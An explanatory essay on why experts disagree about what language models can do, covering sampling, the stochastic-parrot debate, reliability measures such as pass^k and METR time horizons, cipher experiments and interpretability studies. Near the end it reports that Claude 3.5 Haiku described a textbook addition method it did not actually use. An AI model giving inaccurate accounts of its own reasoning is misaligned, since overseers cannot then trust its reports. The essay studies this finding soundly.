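# Why people reach opposite verdicts on what language models can do

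## Language models and the two verdicts on them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on web pages, books and transcripts until it is good at predicting what comes next, then train it further to hold a conversation, write code or work through a problem. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

Experts disagree about what language models can do. Some think the models recombine text they have seen before, while others think they reason, if unevenly. Both sides can point to real transcripts. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense (cited in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

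### From probabilities to text

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the process with the opening "The cat sat on the". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers of arithmetic, and at each layer the list for one token can take in information from the tokens before it, so the numbers for "sat" may come to encode that the cat did the sitting. From the numbers at the last position, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark".

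To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the opening, and runs the longer sequence through the model again. A three-page answer takes a few thousand draws. Early draws constrain later ones, because once "banana" is in the sentence, the model is continuing a sentence about a banana.

Whoever runs the model can set how much chance enters, through a number known as the temperature. The model first gives each token a score, and the formula for turning scores into probabilities, as it stands in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is:

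chance of token v = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

Here z_v is the score of token v, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with made-up scores of 2 for "mat", 1 for "sofa" and 0 for "banana". At a temperature of 1, "mat" has a chance of about 67%, "sofa" 24% and "banana" 9%. At 0.5, "mat" rises to 87% and "banana" drops below 2%. At 2, the chances are closer together, at roughly 51%, 31% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the top token approaches 100%.

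The answer in a chat window is one sample from a range of answers the model could have produced. Two people can type the same question into the same model, get different answers, and each honestly report what they saw.

### What training and tools add

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model gets a stretch of real text and predicts the next word. A separate program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model behind many of the early disputes, had about 175 billion weights, according to *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the uneven abilities of these systems.

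After pre-training, a language model completes text well but converses poorly. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds. In one, people compare several responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In the other, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, which works for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The second kind matters to the dispute over what models can do because a model rewarded for a correct proof is no longer learning only to imitate what people wrote.

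Many newer models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something as dark as night in the morning light, first high up and later ground, first dry and later drowned. A system that didn't write out its reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the choice line by line. A system that did tested a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The model generates these steps token by token, like any other text, and uses them as input as it continues. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare the difference to that between doing a sum in one's head and doing it with pen and paper.

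Finally, developers can connect a model to tools. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools, stores what the model will need later, and passes results back to the model for another round until the task is finished. A statement about "what the model can do" may therefore refer to the language model alone or to the model with its harness, and people often don't say which.

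### The parrot and the case for understanding

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the sceptical verdict its name. A language model, on their definition, stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

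Their argument starts from the premise that a language pairs forms with meanings. The training data contain only the forms, so they argue that training could not give the model the meanings. The output seems to make sense because readers supply the meaning themselves. People interpret speech and writing by working out what the other person knows and intends, and they do this even when there is no other person. Bender, Gebru and colleagues added that models of the time, such as Google's BERT, had excellent scores on tests of language understanding, but careful changes to the test questions showed that the models were exploiting accidental cues.

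An earlier thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, which van Duijn and colleagues retell, illustrates the first part. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never had access to the world the words refer to.

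The argument about accidental cues concerned particular models and tests, and anyone can repeat the exercise on a newer model. The argument about form and meaning does not depend on scores, so no score can refute it, but a change in training could weaken it. Current models also take in images and sound, and an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received feedback from outside the text on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this makes a model's situation somewhat less like the octopus's. They add that the feedback still reaches the model mostly as text, and that to their knowledge no one has tested whether acting in the world changes the model's internal representations.

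Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a vice president at Google Research, was an early and frank defender of the opposite verdict. He had talked with LaMDA, Google's chatbot. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he responded to the complaint that machine learning is "just statistics" by arguing that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense".

Some of the evidence came from stories typed into LaMDA. In one, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and Bob hides them under a sofa cushion while she is out of the room. Asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer, and added that Bob had moved the glasses. In another exchange, a bowling ball fell on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA identified the bottle as the broken object. When a violin fell on a bowling ball, LaMDA picked the violin. A rule based on word order would have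 failed, because the fragile object comes second in one sentence and first in the other. But a simple association between "broke" and fragile things would have produced both answers, which is a reason for caution. Agüera y Arcas also pointed out that no web page had described these mishaps, so LaMDA could not have copied the answers from its training text.

Agüera y Arcas's philosophical argument is separate from the transcripts. He holds that concepts are patterns of correlation, association and generalisation, and that a neural network can learn them from whatever input it gets. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, wrote about colour in detail, having learned about it through language and through analogy with touch and smell. He also argues that if nobody can specify a test that separates real understanding from fake, we should stop talking about the fake kind.

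Someone who holds the parrot verdict need not accept this. Bender, Gebru and colleagues think language models lack a speaker who means something and answers for its truth, and a transcript cannot show whether there is one. The two sides are closer on the facts than their slogans suggest. Agüera y Arcas readily called LaMDA's talk about its favourite island "bullshitting", because LaMDA had never been to an island and had been trained to give sensible, specific answers whether or not they were true. In a note to the essay, he acknowledges that some replies were off-target or nonsensical, but he doesn't give a count. Readers can therefore tell that LaMDA could produce the answer about Alice, but not how often it would.

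Goldstein and Levinstein question whether we can infer what a model ends up with from how it learns. They grant that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, but it might still come to do so because that helps it predict text. We therefore need to investigate whether it has. Their view seems right, and it is a reason to doubt confident claims on either side.

The contrast seen with LaMDA and GPT-3 persists in newer models. In 2026 models prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, yet some models fail everyday questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, still listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things most experts thought AI could not do. That entry was out of date within the year. Researchers use the term "jagged capability"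 for strong results on some tasks alongside failures on others that look equally easy, or easier, to people. The Yale Review observes that in humans one skill often predicts related skills. People who expect the same of models will conclude too much from a single good or bad answer.

### Competence, performance and three separate questions

A few terms help distinguish the disputes. A probe is any question, task or measurement used to find out what a model can do. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, meaning the prompt, the tools, the time and the number of attempts. A claim about a capability is incomplete without these conditions, because a model may be able to solve riddles, for example, only when it has room to write out its reasoning. Reliability is how often the model succeeds when it is given the same task again, or a version with changes that should not matter.

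In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms competence, for the underlying ability, and performance, for what shows on a given occasion. A pupil who can add may misread "how many are left?" as "how many are there altogether?" and write down the wrong number, which is a poor performance despite intact competence. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer to a sum that is beyond them performs well without the competence.

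Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* for applying the distinction to machines, and drew on research with infants and apes. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but they do this because their hands are clumsy, not because they don't know that things fall. When experimenters staged puppet shows in which an object floated without support, babies stared at it for longer, as if surprised.

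Researchers can test the claim that an obstacle is hiding an ability by removing the obstacle. This partly answers the worry that "competence" becomes an excuse for every failure. Firestone's other example is chimpanzees, which do not learn to speak but also lack the vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because he failed even with the obstacle removed, his case is much better evidence of a missing ability than chimpanzees' lack of speech was.

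Researchers can test a language model without asking it questions. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. Another is to check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The first method also requires the model to handle a question about sentences, and an extra requirement like this is called an auxiliary demand. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding methods for testing grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer weights and less training data. The figures describe models from before 2025 and may not apply to the largest models of 2026, but test designers still need to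 consider auxiliary demands.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, a definition that doesn't refer to human-style knowledge. Two people who agree on every score can still disagree about a model's competence if they disagree about which conditions are fair, such as whether the model should have been allowed to write out intermediate steps.

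People often treat three separate questions as one: whether the model can ever do the task, how often it does it, and what method it uses.

One success under known conditions is strong evidence that a model can do something, provided that luck and a remembered answer are both unlikely. A single failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, since another run or a clearer prompt might have succeeded. Measuring how often the model succeeds takes many runs, and a striking success or failure counts as only one. How the model reached its answer is hardest to establish, because a general procedure, a memorised passage and a lucky cue in the wording can all produce the same text. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the question in ways that would defeat a shortcut, or examine the model's internal workings.

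Much of the disagreement over language models comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another. Someone posts a foolish reply and concludes that the model cannot reason, when the reply shows only that it does not always succeed. Others take a brilliant reply as proof that the model reasons as people do, though it shows only that the model can succeed at least once. The same mistake is made about the parrot verdict, often by its own supporters. That verdict is a claim about method, so neither a high test score nor a wrong answer about a car wash can settle it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues expressly allowed that a large enough model might manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding.

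## Right on one run, wrong on the next

A model can succeed at a task on some runs and fail on others. Its success probability, p, is the chance that it succeeds on one run of a given task, with a given prompt and set-up. If p is 0.7, someone who tries the question once has a 70% chance of coming away impressed and a 30% chance of seeing the model blunder. One transcript of the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence about p, and a better estimate requires repeated runs.

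Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, reduces the variation between runs but does not reliably eliminate it, although in theory it should. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked six models questions about compass directions, such as which way you are facing if you are watching the sun set, up to 30 times each. With the temperature at zero and the same starting point for the random numbers, most scores varied less, but no setting made every model repeat itself exactly. Only a small version of Llama always did, and it ran on a single Mac, while the others ran in data centres. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score also depended on which company's servers delivered it. Over 90 repeats each, it averaged 83.3% through Microsoft and 84.0% through OpenAI, a small gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

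Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine rounds every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 1,000 and then adding another 0.4 gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 1, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. In a data centre, the order can change with the number of other people using the service. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. They can then change which token the software picks, and the model continues the text differently.

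Those models date from 2024, but newer ones vary too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which reasoning models did not. All 15 still sometimes succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another.

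### The best of several runs, or all of them

A benchmark score is normally the average of p over many questions. Two other measures describe what happens when someone runs each question several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs of a question are independent, then for that question:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

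The score for the whole benchmark is again the average over its questions.

Consider two imaginary models. Model X always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest. Model Y solves every question with p = 0.7. On a single run through the benchmark, both average 70%. They come apart as the runs add up:

| Runs per question | X, on either measure | Y, at least one right (pass@k) | Y, all right (pass^k) |
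|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% | 49% |
| 3 | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |

A programmer who asks Y for five versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the tests will find that Y can do nearly everything. An airline that wants Y to handle refunds unattended needs it to get the same request right all five times, and will find that it can trust Y with about one kind of request in six. They will disagree about Y even though both are right. They could disagree about X only over which questions to ask it.

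The programmer's view holds only if somebody can recognise the good run. Software tests can do that for code, and a proof checker can do it for mathematics. A patient with five conflicting answers about a drug has no such check, so the 99.8% chance that at least one is right is of little use. Taking the most common answer helps somewhat. At least three of Y's five answers will be right 84% of the time, which is better than the 70% for a single answer but well below 99.8%.

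Evaluators do not know p, so they have to estimate these figures by running a question a limited number of times, n, and counting the successes, c. The obvious method, putting c/n into the formulas in place of p, gives the wrong result on average. For a question with p = 0.5, the true pass^2 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With two runs, both succeed a quarter of the time and the estimate is 100%, one succeeds half the time and the estimate is 25%, and neither succeeds a quarter of the time and the estimate is zero. These average 37.5%, which makes the model look more dependable than it is. For pass@2, the same method gives 62.5% on average, while the true value is 75%.

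The standard estimators avoid this by counting groups of runs:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts all the groups of k runs that the evaluator could have picked from the n. C(n − c, k) counts the groups with only failures, and C(c, k) counts those with only successes. With ten runs, seven successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups. One contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 99.2% for pass@3 and 29.2% for pass^3. In the two-run example, the method gives the correct values, 25% and 75%, on average. The estimate for a single question can still be far off, which is one reason a published score needs an error bar.

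### One wrong claim among twenty

A longer answer is also more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. About 34% of such answers will contain exactly one error, and about 12% will contain more.

The typical faulty answer, then, has 19 true claims and one false one, and the true ones make the false one more believable. A reader who checks five claims at random has a 75% chance of finding no error. If they find none, they will reasonably trust the rest and think the model knows the field. Another reader of the same answer, who happens to know the subject of the false claim, will see a falsehood stated confidently and may wonder what else the model made up.

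Small error rates matter more for agents, which may take a hundred steps to finish a task. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, all hundred succeed only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

But errors are rarely independent. In an extreme case, all 20 claims depend on how the model interpreted the question, so they are all right 97% of the time and all wrong 3% of the time. Each claim is as accurate as before, but now 97% of answers have no errors. At the other extreme, no answer has more than one error, and only 40% of answers have none. So accuracy per claim does not determine how many answers a reader can use without correcting them. Real errors probably cluster to some degree, because a model takes its own earlier text as input, and a wrong birth year in one sentence can lead to a wrong age in the next.

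Checking also affects how often an answer is entirely correct. If the model rechecks its 20 claims and fixes two-thirds of the wrong ones, accuracy per claim rises from 97% to 99%, and the share of answers with no errors rises from 54% to 82%. If it also makes one in every hundred correct claims wrong, that share is only 67%. If the check relies on the same misconception as the original claim, it may fix nothing. External checks, such as running the code or looking up the date, are less likely to repeat the model's mistake. An agent that notices a failed step and tries again can therefore succeed much more often than you would expect from multiplying the success rates of each step, provided it can undo the failed step.

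### Where real models fall between X and Y

Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In it, a language model works as a customer-service agent. It talks to a customer played by another language model, and it can look up records, issue refunds, change bookings and cancel orders under the company's rules. Yao and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly because a company that uses such an agent cares whether the tenth customer gets the same treatment as the first.

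Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, moved the idea into a car. Their simulated driver asks a voice assistant to change the route, find a charging station or open the sunroof. The assistant has 58 tools and must obey 19 rules. Of the 240 tasks, 100 are ordinary requests. In another 90, Kirmayr and colleagues removed a tool or a piece of information so that nobody could fulfil the request, and the assistant passes if it admits this. The last 50 are ambiguous, and the assistant has to settle what the driver wants by looking up the driver's preferences or, failing that, by asking. These are the results of three runs per task for two of the strongest models in the test:

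| Model and type of task | Solved in at least one run | Solved in all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary | 88% | 66% |
| GPT-5, impossible | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-5, ambiguous | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 93% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ambiguous | 68% | 46% |

On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 averaged 46% per run. With that average, a model like X would have solved 46% of the tasks at least once and the same 46% every time, while a model like Y would have solved 84% at least once and 10% every time. GPT-5 fell in between, solving 36% of the tasks every time, 32% only sometimes, and 32% never.

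METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found nearly the same division in quite different work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third and varied on the rest. "Always" may overstate the consistency in both cases, since a model with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass three runs out of three 73% of the time. The split explains why people who test a model on a handful of tasks can form such firm and different impressions, since some will have tried only tasks on which the model is consistent.

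When the model failed in the car, it was often at something it did correctly on other runs. GPT-5 sometimes checked the weather before opening the sunroof, as the rules required, and sometimes didn't. Kirmayr and colleagues take this to mean that the model can follow the rule but doesn't do so consistently. The most common error they found was premature action, in which the assistant acted before gathering the information it needed. They counted a wrong action as a failure even if the assistant corrected it afterwards, because a device that moves unexpectedly can distract the driver.

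Kirmayr and colleagues reviewed all of GPT-5's failures in five runs per task and found that the simulated driver, not the model, had caused some of them. On the ordinary tasks, the driver made errors in only 2.4% of runs, but these lowered pass^5 by six percentage points because a task passes only if all five runs succeed. On the ambiguous tasks, driver errors lowered it by eight points. Pass^k therefore reflects the consistency of the whole set-up, not just the model. Still, GPT-5's gap between occasional and consistent success is 32 points, far more than eight, so most of it comes from the model.

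### Whether reliability is keeping up

There are two good bodies of evidence on whether reliability is rising as fast as peak ability, and at first sight they conflict.

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability is lagging badly. They drew on aviation and nuclear engineering, where erratic machines are unacceptable even if they perform well on average, and defined twelve measures. These cover whether an agent behaves the same way on every run, whether it withstands faults and rewording, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. For repeated success on one task, they use (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and average the result over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Model X would score 1 and model Y 0.16.

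Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. Over 24 months of model releases, the agents' overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models estimated their own chances of success much better and broke the customer-service rules less often. But consistency from run to run improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so they vary more from run to run. The formula may also explain some of the smaller models' consistency, because it counts a weak model that fails every time as perfectly consistent.

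Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures to be independent of accuracy. A model that went from solving the same half of the tasks on every run to solving the same nine-tenths would show no gain in consistency, though its users would see far fewer failures. The flat line is therefore compatible with a large rise in how often models succeed. Steadiness at a given level of skill has hardly improved, and that still matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent to work alone. The researchers point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

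METR's evidence is more encouraging. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed to measure a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The length refers to how long skilled people take, and the model itself is usually faster. METR now runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In one common way of writing such a curve:

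chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that at GPT-5's release METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The first figure is five and a half times the second, though both describe the same model on the same tasks, so people who report different figures will seem to be describing different models. Extrapolating the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could swing the result.

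Across models, METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. This follows from the formula if b stays roughly constant, because the two horizons then double at the same rate and the 80% horizon is shorter by a fixed factor. For GPT-5 that factor is five and a half, or about two and a half doublings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest 50% horizon of a public model at 27 hours. If GPT-5's factor still held, such a model would complete tasks of about five hours 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours roughly nine months later.

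This may not hold for every model. In late 2025, METR's estimate of the leading model's 50% horizon jumped from 173 minutes (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) to 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5), while the 80% horizon stayed near half an hour. The size of the jump was uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the Opus figure a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model had not changed.

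Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while above thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the range where difficulty barely changes, so a small change in ability can move the horizon a lot. This makes it risky to compare the growth of the two horizons over a short period, though the trend over years is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

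An 80% horizon also differs from pass^k. A model that solves four tasks in five every time and always fails the fifth has the same 80% success rate as a model that solves each task four times in five, and METR's division of GPT-5's tasks into thirds suggests a mixture of the two. The two bodies of evidence can therefore both be right. As models improve, they come to nearly always solve tasks that used to come out differently from run to run. Harder tasks then become the ones with varying results, and users start asking for those. Reliability on a fixed task has risen a great deal, but it probably feels much as it did two years ago at the limit of what the newest model can do, where people do much of their testing and arguing.

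Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks even the 80% horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of an ordinary working week. But Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of ability and are not METR's own measurements. The 80% mark is also sensitive to bad requests, since no model could reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over were impossible as stated.

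People don't succeed every time either. METR bases the length of most of its tasks on how long successful human attempts took, leaving out failed ones. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

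## Recall, shortcuts and general methods inside one model

A language model may recall a stored answer, follow a shortcut that works in most cases, or run a general procedure that works in all of them, and it may do several of these on the same question. A pupil multiplying 25 by 12 might likewise remember that four 25s make 100, notice that the answer has to end in a zero, and work out the rest on paper. People often treat "parrot" and "reasoner" as the only two options for how a model gets its answers, which leaves out this kind of mixing.

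### A cipher that separates the methods

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for a task on which each method would produce a different pattern of results. They chose the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. To decode it, you move each letter back three places, so F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T. The alphabet wraps around, so moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

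In most tasks the easy cases are also the common ones, which makes skill hard to tell from memory. In this cipher, a shift of 13 takes the most work, because the right letter is 13 places away in either direction, but it is also by far the most common shift on the web, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. The experimenters can also choose any string of letters as the answer, so they control how probable the answer is.

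Each method would produce a different pattern of scores. A model that applied the rule perfectly would score 100% at every shift. One that relied on memory would do well at 13 and badly at most other shifts, and one that favoured likely text would do better when the answer was an ordinary word. A model that applied the rule but occasionally slipped would do worse the further each letter had to move. Suppose it slipped on 1% of single-place moves. A seven-letter word at shift 1 takes seven moves, so the model would decode it correctly 93% of the time. At shift 12 the same word takes 84 moves, and the figure drops to 43%. At shift 25 it returns to 93%, provided the model moves each letter one place in the opposite direction instead of 25 places.

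Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, so their scores don't describe current models. They used seven-letter strings that all split into two tokens, and sorted them into five groups by how probable an older model, GPT-2, found them, from words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 had to decode 100 strings from each group at every shift from 1 to 25. When it had to answer directly, it got nothing right at most shifts. With a prompt that showed it how to decode one letter at a time, it averaged 32%. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, it was almost perfect, so it could do the arithmetic, and most of its errors came from the auxiliary demand of handling letters.

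GPT-4's results showed three of the four patterns at once. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but it also jumped at 13, and common words did much better than nonsense. To separate the effects, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·I + b₂·A + b₃·F + b₄·n + b₅·min(n, 26 − n)

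Here p is the success probability, I and A are the log-probabilities of the coded text and of the answer, F is how often the shift occurs in a large sample of web text, and n is the shift. The last term is the smallest number of places the model has to move each letter. The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and both measures of distance all had effects far too large to be due to chance.

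The researchers also compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote down as it worked with the final answer it gave. These are the counts for two shifts, out of 100 strings in each row:

| Shift and answer | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common word | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, unlikely string | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
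| 13, common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, unlikely string | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

When decoding text with its letters shifted by 13, GPT-4 got 70 common words and 26 unlikely strings right, though its written steps were right 16 times for each. The difference arose when it combined the decoded letters into an answer. If its steps spelled S, T, A, Z, it might still answer STAY, which would be correct if the original word was STAY and the steps contained an error, but wrong if the original string was STAZ.

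The unlikely strings are the best evidence of memory. Guessing a likely word can't produce "xcbrouw", but GPT-4 still recovered 19 such strings at shift 13 despite mistakes in its steps, compared with one at shift 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model had seen shift 13 so often that it could also go directly from the coded text to the answer.

The written steps still mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level of a direct answer. They concluded that the model was doing a noisy kind of reasoning, influenced by memory and by the probability of the answer. This seems to describe the data fairly, though it rests on one task and on the assumption that GPT-4's undisclosed training data resembled the sample of web text.

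### What changed in later models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran a similar test on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. How common the shift was mattered less than in the earlier test. When the answers were probable, o1-preview did about as well at shift 12, which is rare, as at shift 13, and it did worse at shift 12 only when they were less probable. It also used far more tokens at shift 12 to reach similar accuracy.

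In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on Caesar ciphers. At shift 3, it decoded all 25 real-word texts but only 7 of 25 nonsense texts. They attribute the gap to memorised pairs of words and codes. That may be part of it, because shift 3 is the standard textbook example. But at shift 9, which textbooks seldom use, GPT-4o still decoded 17 of the real-word texts and 8 of the nonsense texts. A bias towards likely words explains this gap without memorised pairs.

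Nobody appears to have published the same test for the reasoning models of 2026, so it is unclear how strongly they still favor likely text. The best of them can break harder ciphers. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded letter from the Napoleonic Wars in six hours. The letter was written in 1809 and had gone unsolved for more than 200 years, so the model had no existing solution to recall. But a codebreaker wants the reading that makes sense, so the preference for likely text that causes errors on "xcbrouw" is an advantage in this kind of work and may have helped with the letter.

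### Evidence from inside the model

Test scores only let us infer what method a model uses. Interpretability researchers try to observe the method by studying the model's internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They trained a substitute that approximates parts of the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features affected which others. They then strengthened or suppressed the features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected from the trace.

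When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other works out only the final digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that leads to "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They think it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. So a model's description of its method is poor evidence of that method.

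The model had stored the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, and it used this fact in calculations that an addition table would not contain. The feature for this fact was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to produce the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are counted from 1959, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one meaning "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

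They found that the model used both recall and inference in another example. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that Texas was an intermediate step. But a shortcut also led from Dallas towards Austin without going through Texas.

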